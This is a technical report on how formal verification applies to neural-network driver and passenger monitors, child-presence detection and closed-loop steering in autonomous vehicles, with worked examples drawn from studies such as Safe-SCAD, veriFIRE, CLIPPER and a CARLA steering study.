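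### Passengers in driverless taxis

In an ordinary car, the driver usually notices if a passenger falls ill. A driverless taxi has only its sensors and the operator's remote staff to detect this. Some monitoring tasks are simple. A buckle switch shows whether a belt is fastened, and the car can stay stationary until it is. Checking whether a passenger is still aboard at the end of a ride is also fairly easy, although the camera may miss a person lying on the floor.

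Distinguishing illness from sleep is much harder. In January 2023, San Francisco officials described three cases in which staff at Cruise, which has since closed its taxi service, called emergency services about an unresponsive passenger who turned out to be asleep. Radar that measures breathing could show that a passenger has not stopped breathing, but it could not rule out a stroke or low blood sugar, because people with those conditions also breathe.

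Waymo, the largest US operator, has said on its help pages that it uses cabin cameras to check that cars are clean, find lost property and help in emergencies. It has also said that microphones are on only during calls with support staff. In December 2025 a woman gave birth in one of its taxis on the way to a San Francisco hospital. The company said its staff had noticed unusual activity in the car, called the passenger and alerted emergency services. A person made the decision, which is sensible as long as there are enough staff to respond quickly.

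### Privacy and the shortage of test data

Engineers could find many failures by collecting video from customers' cars, but privacy rules restrict this. The EU distraction rule allows cameras but forbids the system from identifying the person they film. According to the European Commission, the system may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, within a closed loop, and EU data protection law also applies. A car that repeatedly misreads a driver with unusual glasses therefore cannot simply send the images to its manufacturer. These limits are justified, since few people want their employer or insurer to see such recordings, but they make rare failures harder to discover.

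To check whether a monitor works equally well for different groups, researchers need even more sensitive information: faces together with data on age, sex and skin tone. They usually have to recruit paid volunteers, who may be younger and more willing to follow instructions than typical drivers.

Cabin monitors are hard to test on children, who cannot give consent themselves or be left in a hot car. Euro NCAP's *Automatic passenger airbag disabling systems* (2025) describes a standard method designed to avoid human subjects, especially children, though it still requires a small woman. For child detection, manufacturers may use human subjects if they follow ethical and privacy guidelines. If they used machine learning, they must also disclose the number, ages and sizes of the people in their development data and show that the data includes children from newborns to six-year-olds.

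Dummies fill part of the gap. Automotive Testing Technology International describes a newborn dummy from Messring that simulates 30 breaths a minute. Another maker, 4activeSystems, says Euro NCAP certified its newborn dummy in July 2025 and the rest of its range, up to age six, in 2026.

A dummy that works for one sensor may be useless for another. A dummy for radar needs a chest that moves and reflects radio waves like a child's, while one for a camera network needs a realistic face and skin. Euro NCAP therefore approves dummies for particular sensor types and asks for direct comparisons with human data. It also does not accept dummies as the only source of development data, because children's breathing varies. Computer-generated images can add variety to camera data, but they also need to be compared with real recordings.

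## How verification can be applied to driver and passenger monitors

Verification researchers have studied cabin monitors much less than road perception. In the clearest published example, members of Safe-SCAD, the wearable-sensor project mentioned earlier, verified a network that predicts how a driver will take back control. It is unclear whether anyone has published comparable proofs for seat occupancy, child presence or drowsiness. The specifications below for those tasks are therefore proposals, and their numbers are illustrative.

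### Predicting how a driver will take over

Researchers from the University of Virginia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of York built Safe-SCAD as a proof of concept. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)*, it consists of a neural network, methods for verifying it, and a controller that alerts the driver. The project also produced DeepCert, the haze study described earlier.

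In *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021) designed the system for automated lane keeping, which the UN first regulated in 2020. This feature keeps a car in its lane at up to 60 km/h while the driver does something else. When the car approaches conditions outside its operational design domain, the feature prompts the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which can mean stopping in a motorway lane. The UK government proposed giving an inattentive driver 15 seconds to regain attention before the car starts this manoeuvre.

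The system collects data from three sources. Eye-tracking glasses record where the driver looks and for how long. A smartwatch uses light to measure heart rate, and it uses the skin's electrical response to measure sweating. The car supplies its speed, steering angle, lane position and pedal positions.

A network called DeepTake uses these data to predict whether the driver would respond to a request to take over, how long the response would take, and how well the driver would then handle the car. Its accuracy on data from a driving simulator was 96% for the intention to respond, 93% for the time and 83% for the quality. These figures do not show that the resulting alerts make drivers safer.

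Calinescu and colleagues consider this accuracy sufficient because the lane keeping system can always stop the car. This is a good argument for the first output, whether the driver will respond, because the car stops if DeepTake wrongly expects a response. The argument is weaker for the third output, takeover quality, because a driver who grabs the wheel and steers badly has responded, so the car does not stop. The quality prediction is also the least accurate, and is wrong about one time in six. Since 2023 the UN rules have allowed lane keeping systems to operate at up to 130 km/h, which makes both a clumsy takeover and a stop in the lane more dangerous.

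### Asking Marabou about slow and fast drivers

John Grese, Corina Pasareanu and Erfan Pakdamanian published a formal analysis of the project's takeover predictor in 2021. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu explain the method, which uses the verifier Marabou to answer three kinds of question. For example, a network might classify a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast from x, one recorded set of sensor values.

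```
local robustness:      for every x' within distance δ of x,  label(x') = label(x)
targeted robustness:   for every x' within distance δ of x,  label(x') ≠ t
sensitivity:           as for local robustness, but only one input value changes
```

Here t is the one label that the network must not output. Targeted robustness is often easier to prove because it allows harmless confusions between other labels. For example, suppose a network scores a driver 2.0 for "slow", 1.6 for "medium" and −0.5 for "fast", and a verifier shows that each score can change by at most 0.3 within the perturbation set. These bounds allow "medium" to rise to 1.9 while "slow" falls to 1.7, so they do not prove local robustness. But "fast" can reach only −0.2, which is below the lowest possible score for "slow", so targeted robustness holds when t is "fast".

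The choice of t matters more than the guidance suggests. Grese and Pasareanu give the example of proving that a fast driver is never labelled "slow", which they describe as ruling out the worst-case prediction. For a takeover, the opposite error is worse, because a slow driver labelled "fast" may get no alert, while a fast driver labelled "slow" only gets an unnecessary one. A safety engineer would therefore try to prove that slow drivers are never labelled "fast".

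An engineer can also use Marabou to find the smallest δ that changes the answer. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes Marabou's analysis as complete, so the engineer can search for this δ by repeatedly halving the range. If Marabou finds a counterexample at 0.4 and proves the property at 0.2, this δ lies between them, and the next query uses 0.3. Ten such steps shrink the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

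Sensitivity queries show which measurements the network depends on most. If changing the pulse by two beats per minute alters the prediction, but the steering angle can vary widely without altering it, the prediction is more vulnerable to small errors in the smartwatch's pulse reading. An asymmetric query sets separate limits for increases and decreases, so it can show that a smaller change in pulse alters the prediction when the pulse rises than when it falls.

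As with brightness and rotation, guarantees for two separate changes do not cover both changes happening together. Suppose the margin is 1 − a − b, where a and b are errors in two measurements, each between 0 and 0.6. Either error alone leaves a margin of at least 0.4, but together they can reduce it to −0.2, which changes the answer.

DeepTake's inputs are easier for a verifier to handle than camera images because there are far fewer of them. However, they have different units, so δ needs a scale for each. If engineers divide every value by its standard deviation, δ = 0.1 allows a change of up to a tenth of a standard deviation in both heart rate and gaze position. A smartwatch with a loose strap may record no pulse at all, which is far outside the perturbation set, so the car needs a separate check for missing or impossible values.

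### Safe regions as a check during the drive

A car cannot look up a local robustness result for a driver it has never seen. Grese and Pasareanu therefore describe DeepSafe, a technique that verifies larger regions in advance:

1. Group the recorded examples into clusters, and keep splitting until every example in a cluster has the same label.
2. Find the centre of each cluster.
3. Use the verifier to find a radius r within which the network always gives that label.
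4. Store the centre, the radius and the label as a "safe region".

During the drive, the car only has to measure the distance from the current sensor values to the stored centres. If the distance to any centre is less than r, an existing proof covers the network's answer, so the car does not need to run a verifier.

Inside a safe region, the network's answer is known before it runs, so the check does not make the network more accurate there. The check is useful because the region is centred on recorded drivers who had the same label, which makes the answer more credible. The proof covers only the network's prediction. It does not show whether a driver will react in time, and a new driver with the same pulse and gaze could still behave differently from the recorded ones.

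Safe-SCAD uses this information conservatively. It rates the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive based on the car's speed and the predicted time and quality of the takeover. If DeepTake predicts no response, the rating is "inattentive". Calinescu and colleagues also planned to lower the rating whenever the sensor values fall outside the regions verified as robust, but this part was still under development in 2021.

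The rule makes the system more cautious with unusual drivers, which may be unfair to them. Someone with a heart condition, for instance, could fall outside the verified regions on every trip and receive constant alerts while paying full attention. Engineers could detect this problem by measuring how often each group of drivers falls outside the regions.

*Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving*, Calinescu's later account of the project, describes DeepDECS, a method that uses verification at two stages. Before release, the results help to estimate how often the network is wrong, so that engineers can design a controller that allows for these errors. During the drive, further checks indicate how much the controller should rely on each prediction.

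Suppose a network mistakes 52 of 1,000 inattentive drivers in the test data for attentive, an error rate of 5.2%. If the readings for 700 of these drivers lie in verified regions and account for only seven of the errors, the error rate is 1% for that group and 15% for the other 300. A controller that can check whether the current reading lies in a verified region can then accept the prediction if it does and sound an alert if it doesn't. Engineers have to measure both error rates, because the verification results would not help the controller decide which predictions to accept if the rates were equal.

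### Choosing when to alert the driver

The Safe-SCAD controller is ordinary software, which makes it easier to analyse than the network. It takes in the driver's attention level, the alerts that are on and the speed setting, and decides which alerts to use and whether to slow down. A good controller balances risk, nuisance to the driver and the progress of the journey.

Calinescu and colleagues model the driver and the controller as a continuous-time Markov chain, a system that jumps between states at random times. Each possible jump has a rate, which is one divided by the average waiting time. If the controller takes half a second to act on average, for example, the rate is 2 per second. The next state depends on how the rates compare. Assume that a chime brings a semi-attentive driver back after 10 seconds on average, while the same driver would drift into inattention after 40. The rates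 are 0.1 and 0.025 per second, so the driver recovers first with a probability of

```
0.1 / (0.1 + 0.025) = 80%
```

Even a simple controller has a huge number of possible designs. Two alerts that can each be on or off and two speed settings give eight combinations. The controller has to choose one in each of 16 situations in which the driver is not fully attentive, which gives 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, possible controllers. A computer that assessed a million of them per second would need almost nine years to assess them all. The researchers instead use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best designs found so far. A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the expected risk, nuisance and progress of each design.

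The result is a set of controllers for which the search found no alternative that is better on one measure and no worse on the others.

The researchers call the controller formally verified, but the calculation holds only for the Markov chain. The chain does not track how long a driver has been in a state, so it treats someone who has been drowsy for an hour the same as someone who has just become drowsy. The rates for changes in attention must come from studies of real drivers, and Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are much harder to determine than the controller's timing. If drivers get used to the chime and recover after 30 seconds instead of 10, the probability in the example falls from 80% to 57%.

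### One-sided specifications

Most of the Safe-SCAD approach carries over to other cabin monitors, but each monitor needs its own specification. A miss is usually much worse than a false alarm, so the most important property to verify is that no perturbation in the set leads to the dangerous answer, even if some lead to errors in the cautious direction.

For an occupied seat, let s(x) be the network's score for "occupied" minus its score for "empty". The property for an image x0 of an occupied seat is

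```
s(x) > 0   for every x in S(x0)
```

With only two classes, this is the same as local robustness, applied only to images of occupied seats. With three or more classes, the one-sided property is weaker. If 0 stands for attentive, 1 for semi-attentive and 2 for inattentive, an engineer can choose between two versions for a driver whose true level is 2:

```
strict:    level(x) = 2   for every x in S(x0)
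lenient:   level(x) ≠ 0   for every x in S(x0)
```

The lenient version allows "semi-attentive", which is acceptable only if the car still issues an alert at that level. An engineer therefore has to know what the car does with each answer before writing the specification.

| Monitor | True state | Answer to rule out | Property against false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat occupancy | Occupied seat | "Empty" | An empty seat never becomes "occupied" |
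| Driver attention | Inattentive driver | "Attentive" | An attentive driver never becomes "inattentive" |
| Child presence | Child in a parked car | "No child" | An empty car never triggers the alarm |
| Passenger airbag | Small child or rear-facing seat | "Airbag on" | An adult never gets "airbag off" |

A one-sided specification is unsuitable for airbags, where either error can kill.

The perturbation set for a cabin camera can be simpler than for a road camera because the seats do not move far and the camera has its own infrared lamps. Two numbers describe a useful range of lighting:

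```
new value = g · old value + b
```

The factor g represents stronger or weaker lamps, and b represents sunlight spread evenly over the seat. As in the Airbus study, an extra layer in front of the network can represent this formula. The verifier can cap values above 1 with a ReLU, because the smaller of v and 1 equals 1 − ReLU(1 − v). Capping makes the images more realistic but can add an unstable ReLU for every pixel value that may or may not reach the cap.

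Sunlight through a side window usually falls on only part of the seat. To cover this, b would have to apply to a region with a movable edge. The edge's position is harder to encode because it changes which pixels are bright. Engineers could instead verify several fixed shadow patterns separately.

### A wildfire detector as a model

The industrial project *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) provides a good template for these properties. It verified a network from the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems that detects new wildfires in infrared images taken from aircraft. As with a monitor for children left in parked cars, a missed detection can be fatal, and frequent false alarms would make the system useless.

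The researchers take an image b of the background and add the pattern t of a small fire, multiplied by a strength α. As the fire becomes stronger, the detector's score f should not fall below its value at the original strength:

```
f(b + α·t) ≥ f(b + t)   for every α from 1 to a chosen maximum
```

Since b and t are fixed, only α varies. The verifiers settled every query of this kind in less than five minutes. The property allows the score to rise and then fall, as long as it never drops below its starting value. It also does not guarantee a detection, because a network that gives every image the same low score satisfies it.

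A second property closes this gap by requiring the score to stay above the alarm threshold. Refaeli and colleagues chose the threshold from recordings of flights without fires, to keep false alarms below the rate users accept. They then found the weakest fire the detector could reliably detect and used the verifier to check whether it detects all fires of at least that strength, for every permitted position and amount of blur. Four numbers vary in this property, and it was substantially harder to verify.

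The researchers also had to approximate the blur, because verifiers cannot handle the sensor manufacturer's simulation of it. They trained another network to imitate the simulation and placed it in front of the detector. A proof then covers only the imitated blur, and showing how closely this matches the real blur requires separate evidence, as with the generated road images discussed earlier.

The same method suits a radar that detects breathing. To a reasonable approximation, the reflection from a child's moving chest adds to the reflections from the seats and the roof, just as the fire adds to its background. An engineer could record an empty cabin, add a breathing signal of variable strength and verify that the score stays above the threshold. Adding signals this way is wrong for camera images because a child hides the part of the seat behind them.

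### A monitor that always raises the alarm

A child detector that sounds whenever somebody locks the car would pass both Euro NCAP's sensing tests and a one-sided verification, which checks only for missed children. Because the detector's output does not depend on its input, a verifier would almost instantly certify it for every image of a child and every perturbation set. Certified training that penalises only misses would tend to produce such a network.

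The specification therefore needs a second property for cars without a child. Engineers can check both properties from the same kind of bounds. For each image of an occupied seat, the verifier computes a lower bound on the score s over the perturbation set. For each image of an empty seat, it computes an upper bound. If the monitor reports "occupied" whenever the score exceeds a threshold τ, the choice of τ determines which images it can certify:

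| Image | Bound on the score | Certified at τ = 0 | Certified at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | at least 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Small child | at least 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Empty seat | at most −0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Empty seat with a coat | at most 0.4 | No | Yes |

No threshold certifies all four images, because the child requires τ below 0.1 and the coat requires τ of at least 0.4. If the bounds are loose, a better verifier may resolve the conflict. If they are exact, the network itself confuses some images of a child with some images of a coat, and engineers have to retrain it or add a sensor.

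False alarms need a strict limit because few alarms would be genuine. A family that locks its car four times a day does so 1,460 times a year. If the empty car triggered the alarm once in every 1,000 times it was locked, the family would get about three false alarms every two years and would almost certainly never have a real one. Certificates for empty seats can rule out false alarms caused by changes in lighting, but the things people leave in cars, such as shopping bags, dogs and balloons, are too varied for any perturbation set to cover. The manufacturer has to estimate that part of the false-alarm rate from recordings of ordinary use.

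### Voting over ten frames

A seat monitor can classify ten frames and follow the majority instead of relying on a single frame, so it can give the right answer even if it misclassifies some of the ten.

If the verifier certifies six of ten frames of an occupied seat, each of those six yields an "occupied" vote under any lighting change in its perturbation set. Even if the other four all yield "empty" votes, "occupied" wins six to four. With only five certified frames, the vote could end in a tie, so the system needs a rule for ties.

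The rule can also favour caution. If the monitor reports "empty" only when at least q of n frames agree, then n − q + 1 certified frames are enough to rule that report out:

| Votes needed to report "empty" | Certified frames needed to protect an occupied seat | Certified frames needed to guarantee "empty" for an empty seat |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 of 10 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 |

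The third column shows the downside of caution. When the monitor needs all ten votes to treat a seat as empty, one misread frame of an empty seat triggers a false alarm.

Counting certified frames can underestimate the robustness of the vote because it allows the lighting to change separately in every frame, even though ten frames taken within a second usually become brighter or darker together. For example, if five frames are certified and the other five each fail at a different brightness, then at most one frame is wrong at any single brightness, and at least nine of the ten votes are correct. A verifier that uses one shared brightness for all ten frames could prove this, but it would have to analyse ten copies of the network at once.

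Voting helps much less when all the frames have the same problem. If each frame has a 90% chance of being certifiable and the frames are independent, at least six of ten are certifiable in 99.8% of cases. But if a child's face is hidden in the first frame, it is probably still hidden in the tenth. If all ten frames succeed or fail together, the figure is only 90%, the same as for a single frame. To get more independent votes, the monitor could spread its frames over several minutes or wait until somebody moves.

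The certificates in this argument come from recorded videos. A verifier that takes seconds or minutes per frame is too slow to run in a car, so the manufacturer would check in advance how many recorded clips have enough certified frames. A network with a known Lipschitz constant is an exception because it gives a certified radius with every prediction.

Driver monitors have less time to vote across frames. At ten frames a second, a vote over ten frames takes a full second, as long as a short microsleep. Detecting sleep also requires tracking how long the eyes stay closed, which ordinary software can do by counting frames. Eyes that are closed for three seconds appear in 30 frames. If the counter restarts after any frame labelled "open", one error can prevent the alert. Even if each frame has a 95% probability of being certifiable, the probability that all 30 are certifiable is only 21%, assuming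 independence. If the alert requires only 24 of the 30 frames, the probability that enough frames are certifiable rises above 99.9%, but a drowsy driver who is blinking slowly is then more likely to trigger the sleep alert.

### A seat-occupancy result worked through

A manufacturer might collect 1,000 images of occupied seats and run a verifier on each, with the lighting range described above. If the verifier proves for 900 of them that the network never reports "empty", the certified share in the sample is 90%, but the share among all images of occupied seats captured in use may be lower.

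Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading a random sample can be. If n values between 0 and 1 are independent draws from the same source, the probability that their average exceeds the true average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this probability to 5% gives

```
t = √( ln 20 / (2n) ) = √( 3.00 / 2000 ) ≈ 0.039
```

The manufacturer can therefore be 95% confident that the verifier would certify at least 90% − 3.9% = 86.1% of such images. This limit is cautious because the inequality holds for any values between 0 and 1. An exact calculation for yes-or-no results raises it to about 88%.

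Of the 100 images without a certificate, any that the network gets wrong in their original lighting are the most urgent. If the verifier found a counterexample for an image, the network may fail on it only in rare lighting. The manufacturer could run the verifier for longer on images that have no result.

The calculation depends heavily on where the images come from. If the manufacturer photographed 50 people 20 times each, the images of one person resemble each other and are not independent. Applying the inequality to the 50 people's individual certified shares gives

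```
t = √( 3.00 / 100 ) ≈ 0.173
```

If those shares average 90%, the lower limit falls to 72.7%. Recruiting more people would raise it, but photographing the same people another thousand times would not. The sample must also represent the people who will use the car. A sample of employees in an office car park, for example, contains no toddlers and few people over 70.

A high average certified share, like a high average detection rate, can hide a failure in one group. Suppose the verifier certifies 900 of 1,000 images, of which 950 show adults and 50 show infants. If 890 of the certified images show adults and ten show infants, the certified share is 94% for adults and 20% for infants, who are the passengers least able to help themselves. Engineers should set a target for each group before they run the verifier, and collect enough images of each group to check it.

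For the second property, the manufacturer needs a separate sample of empty seats. If the verifier certifies 970 of 1,000, the same margin gives a lower limit of 93.1%. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the manufacturer can be at least 90% confident that both are right.

The margin shrinks slowly as the sample grows, and reducing it from 0.039 to 0.001 would take about 1.5 million images. If the verifier certifies every image in the sample, a manufacturer can use the rule of three to make a strong claim with far fewer images, as in the stop sign example. To make a strong claim, the manufacturer therefore has to improve the network until uncertified images become rare, and then test it on a new sample.

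### A blanket, a hidden seat and a sleeping adult

The seat-occupancy case assumes that the image contains enough information to give the right answer. That assumption fails for a camera when a blanket covers a child, because the image can be practically the same as one of an empty seat with a bunched-up blanket. The network has to give both images the same answer, so it either raises the alarm for blankets left on empty seats or misses the child. No training method can make the network classify both images correctly, and no verifier can prove that it does.

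Certificates for uncovered children do not reveal this problem, because a change in lighting does not cover the child. The manufacturer could report a very high certified share for a monitor that misses the most vulnerable child.

Radar can detect a child under a blanket because breathing distinguishes the child from the blanket. A specification would vary the strength of the breathing signal, to represent different blankets and positions, and its rate, which falls with age. Robustness to changes in strength is easy to verify, as in the wildfire study. Rate changes the shape of the signal over time nonlinearly, so it is closer to the blur property, which proved difficult to verify. Engineers could divide the range of rates into small steps and verify each, but they would need bounds that also cover the rates between the steps. Newborns often pause in their breathing, so the specification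 would need longer recordings to cover them.

A camera may also be unable to see a seat, for example when a tall adult in front blocks its view of a child behind. The network can still output "empty" with high confidence, based on the visible part of the image. The correct output is "cannot tell", so the specification should forbid "empty" whenever the seat is hidden.

The perturbation set for this property has to contain only plausible obstructions, such as the back of a front seat in a range of positions and shades. If every pixel in the seat area could take any value, as for a sticker on a road sign, the set would include a perfect image of an empty seat, for which "empty" is correct. A simpler solution is to have a conventional program use the front seat's position to calculate whether the camera can see the rear one, although this would not account for the adult's head.

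A runtime monitor that detects unfamiliar images could also help. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) presents such a monitor and proves that images sufficiently close to the training data never trigger it. This limits false warnings but does not guarantee that the monitor reacts to a hidden seat, because an image of one may produce ordinary neuron activations.

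A seat-occupancy monitor can easily detect a sleeping adult, who is large and visible. Sleep is harder for a driver monitor to detect because one image cannot distinguish it from a blink, so the verified property has to cover a sequence of frames. Self-rated drowsiness labels can also be wrong. If a driver answered 6 when the right rating was 8, a verifier may prove that the network gives that wrong answer in any lighting.

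In a driverless taxi, a useful specification is that the network never classifies a motionless passenger as "awake and well", whatever the lighting. The car can then speak to the passenger and call a member of staff if there is no response. This specification is more useful than robustness alone, because a network certified to classify both sleeping and unconscious passengers as "asleep" would be robust but dangerously wrong about the unconscious ones.

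## From single images to a whole drive in simulation

A certificate covers the images in one perturbation set. But a car that steers by camera takes several images a second, and each steering command changes what the camera records next. In this closed loop, the car can leave its lane even if the network has a certificate for every recorded image.

### Errors that add up

Suppose a verifier proves that a network's steering angle stays within 0.5 degrees of the right one on every recorded image of a road. The error could still be in the same direction every time. At 20 mph (8.9 m/s), a car with a wheelbase of 3 metres and a constant error of 0.5 degrees drifts 67 centimetres sideways in about 2.4 seconds, enough to take a typical car to the line in a lane 3.5 metres wide. At 30 m/s, roughly motorway speed, the same drift takes 0.7 seconds.

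Normally the drift changes the camera image, and a good network steers back. The certificates do not cover this correction if their perturbation sets contain only images from the middle of the lane. Adding images from other positions would not be enough, because an off-centre car should steer differently, and proving that its steering hardly changes would verify the wrong property.

A missing certificate does not mean the car will leave its lane, either. At 20 mph, a steering error of 5 degrees lasting a fifth of a second moves the car only about 5 centimetres sideways. The error also turns the car by 3 degrees, but the next few steering commands can correct this.

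### Following every possible state

Reachability analysis deals with the closed loop directly. It describes the vehicle by a short list of numbers called its state, such as position, heading and speed, and computes which states the vehicle could reach. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one time step as

```
next state = state + (F(state) + B · u(state) + e) · δ
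```

Here F describes how the vehicle moves without any command, u is the network's command, B describes the command's effect, e is a disturbance of limited size, and δ is the length of the step. The analysis then works as follows:

1. Start with a set that contains every permitted initial state.
2. Use bound propagation to limit the network's commands for all states in the set.
3. Insert these limits into the equation to get a set that contains every possible next state.
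4. Check that the new set contains no unsafe state, and return to step 2 with the new set.

If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, every drive that begins in the initial set is safe up to the last step. The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, so an unsafe state in one of them doesn't prove that any drive can reach it.

Loose bounds are a bigger problem here than in the analysis of a single image, because any excess in one step widens the range of inputs to the next. If a car starts within 1 metre of the centre of its lane and each command halves its distance from the centre, it is within a millimetre of the centre after ten steps. A program that bounds the position and the correction separately cannot prove this. It adds a position between −1 and 1 metre to a correction between −0.5 and 0.5, which puts the next position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, its bound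 on the distance from the centre is almost 58 metres.

Akinwande and colleagues reduce this effect by passing linear bounds through the network and the vehicle's equations together. By default, their program, CLIPPER, still encloses the states in a box after each step, which loses the relationship between quantities such as position and heading. If the box is too loose, CLIPPER can express later states in terms of the initial state, which preserves more of these relationships but takes longer. It can also split the set of states partway through a drive and follow the pieces separately.

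In tests on 12 standard problems, CLIPPER proved the required property in six of the eight cases where it holds. None of the six tools in the comparison could prove it for the other two, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. The spacecraft has only four state variables, so a system with few variables can still be hard to verify.

### Braking behind another car

Adaptive cruise control is a popular test case because its inputs are a few speeds and distances instead of an image. Tran and colleagues used NNV to analyse a network with five layers of 20 neurons that controls a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car travels at just over 30 m/s, about 60 metres behind another one, which suddenly brakes at 5 m/s². For the next five seconds, or 50 steps, the gap has to satisfy

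```
gap ≥ 10 m + 1.4 s × own speed
```

At 30 m/s this is 52 metres, so a violation means that the car follows too closely, not that it crashes.

Tran and colleagues divided the lead car's initial speed into six ranges between 24 and 30 m/s. With a simple linear model of the two cars, NNV proved the network safe in the three ranges from 27 m/s upwards, in about ten seconds each, and found it unsafe in the three lower ranges. When they added a small friction term to the model, the network was unsafe in all six ranges.

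They attribute the effect to having trained the network on the model without friction. The size of the effect is surprising, as they note. At 30 m/s, friction lowers a car's acceleration by at most 0.045 m/s², which shifts the car by about half a metre in five seconds, and it slows both cars. The safe results probably had very little margin. The friction model also treats time as continuous, while the simpler one uses discrete steps, which may explain part of the difference.

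*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which describes an annual competition for closed-loop verification, includes a current version of the problem. The network size and following rule are the same, but the lead car brakes at only 2 m/s² and starts at least 79 metres ahead. For a version of this problem that uses time steps, Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER needed 0.5 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for the tool immrax and 60 seconds for the tool CORA. A fourth tool, CROWN-Reach, reached no conclusion, but it was designed for continuous time and they had to modify it.

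The newer task is a good test of verification speed but is easy for the network. A car that ignored the lead car and held its speed would still be about 67 metres behind after five seconds, well above the required 52. The proof therefore shows mainly that the network does not accelerate dangerously. In the scenario that Tran and colleagues used, a car that held its speed would hit the lead car within five seconds if the lead car started at 27 m/s or less, and would come within 11 metres of it if the lead car started at 30 m/s.

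The 2026 verification competition for neural networks also had a cruise-control benchmark, with 50 queries about one network. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN earned full marks on this benchmark and the five others in its group. As with the traffic signs, full marks do not show how many properties a tool proved.

A proof in this benchmark does not show that a whole drive is safe, either. Sasaki and colleagues explain that this competition concentrates on networks in isolation, while their own covers closed loops. The benchmark's organisers have not yet published a description of it.

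A closed-loop proof over five seconds does not cover what happens after that. For longer trips, engineers can look for a set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves. If every state in the set leads to a state in the set after one step, a vehicle that starts there stays there forever. The verifier then has to check only one step, but for the whole set rather than the neighbourhood of a few examples. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that does this for control tasks with two to six state variables.

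### Putting the camera in the loop

With a camera, the second step of reachability analysis needs an image for every state in the set, including states in which the car is off course. A generative model can provide these images. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which an aircraft steers itself along a taxiway. A generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the surroundings. The generator and the steering network together form one network with only four inputs, which a verifier can handle. The reliability of the proof then depends on how well the generated images match real ones.

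Ghalan and colleagues avoided this problem in their September 2026 study by using images from fixed positions along a route. They verified the steering error on these images and then estimated from the car's geometry whether that error would take it out of its lane. This is much simpler than reachability analysis, but it replaces the entire feedback loop with an estimate.

### Four steering networks in CARLA

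The study used the driving simulator CARLA and a model of a Tesla Model 3 with one front camera. The networks controlled only the steering, five times a second, while an ordinary controller kept the speed at 20 mph. One route was a highway loop, which the car drove in both directions. The other was a 1.42-mile lap of an urban main road with tighter bends. A conventional program steered the car through the two intersections on this route, which the researchers excluded from all measurements.

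For each road, the researchers trained one network on clear images and one on a mixture of clear, foggy, night-time and low-sun images. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the urban ones have 50,944 and 101,888. Each learned to imitate a larger network, which had learned from a conventional path-following program. Whenever a network in training drifted off course, that program supplied the correction, and they added it to the training data.

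To create a perturbation set, they rendered the scene twice from exactly the same camera position, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog. They then blended the two images:

```
x(s) = clear image + s · (foggy image − clear image),    0 ≤ s ≤ 1
```

As in the haze set, only one number varies, in this case s. The image is clear at s = 0 and shows the full fog at s = 1. If a pixel has the value 0.6 in clear weather and 0.8 in fog, its value at s = 0.5 is 0.7.

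Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 pieces at each position and used CROWN to bound the steering in each piece. With only four pieces, one of the bounds exceeded the tolerance by 7%. Adjusting the slopes, as α-CROWN does, took far longer and hardly helped.

### From lane width to steering tolerance

The lane is 3.500 metres wide and the car, including its mirrors, is 2.164 metres wide. A centred car therefore has (3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres of room on each side.

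Let e be a constant steering error in radians, v the speed and L the wheelbase, which is 3.005 metres. For small angles, the car drifts as follows:

```
unwanted turning rate        =  (v/L) · e
heading error after time t   =  (v/L) · e · t
sideways speed at time t     =  (v²/L) · e · t
sideways drift after time T  =  (v²T² / 2L) · e
```

The drift grows with the square of time because the error first turns the car, and the turned car then moves sideways. The largest acceptable error is the one that uses up exactly 0.668 metres:

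```
e = 2 · L · 0.668 / (v² · T²)
  = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.94² × 1.85²)
  ≈ 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees
```

The networks express steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

T is how long an error persists before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. The formula does not determine T. Ghalan and colleagues set it to 1.85 seconds because the highway laps began to fail at the corresponding steering error, then used the same value on the urban road.

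They compare the tolerance with an average over the whole lap. At each of P positions, they take the steering on the blended image minus the steering on the clear one:

```
average error = (1/P) · Σ [ steering(x_p(s_p)) − steering(x_p(0)) ]
```

The strength s_p can differ from one position to the next. The network is certified for a condition if no choice of strengths makes the average go above 0.0120 or below −0.0120. Ghalan and colleagues chose an average because a brief error in one frame has little effect on the car's path.

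### How the verdicts compare with the drives

The researchers also drove three laps for each combination of network and condition, with the condition always at full strength. The table gives the verifier's verdict and the car's largest distance from the centre of its lane, which must not exceed 0.67 metres. There is no verdict for clear conditions because the verifier has nothing to compare.

| Network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
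|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on clear images | 0.28 m | 0.40 m, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, trained on all conditions | 0.12 m | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Urban road, trained on clear images | 0.42 m | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Urban road, trained on all conditions | 0.40 m | 0.59 m, not certified | 0.30 m, not certified | 0.67 m, certified |

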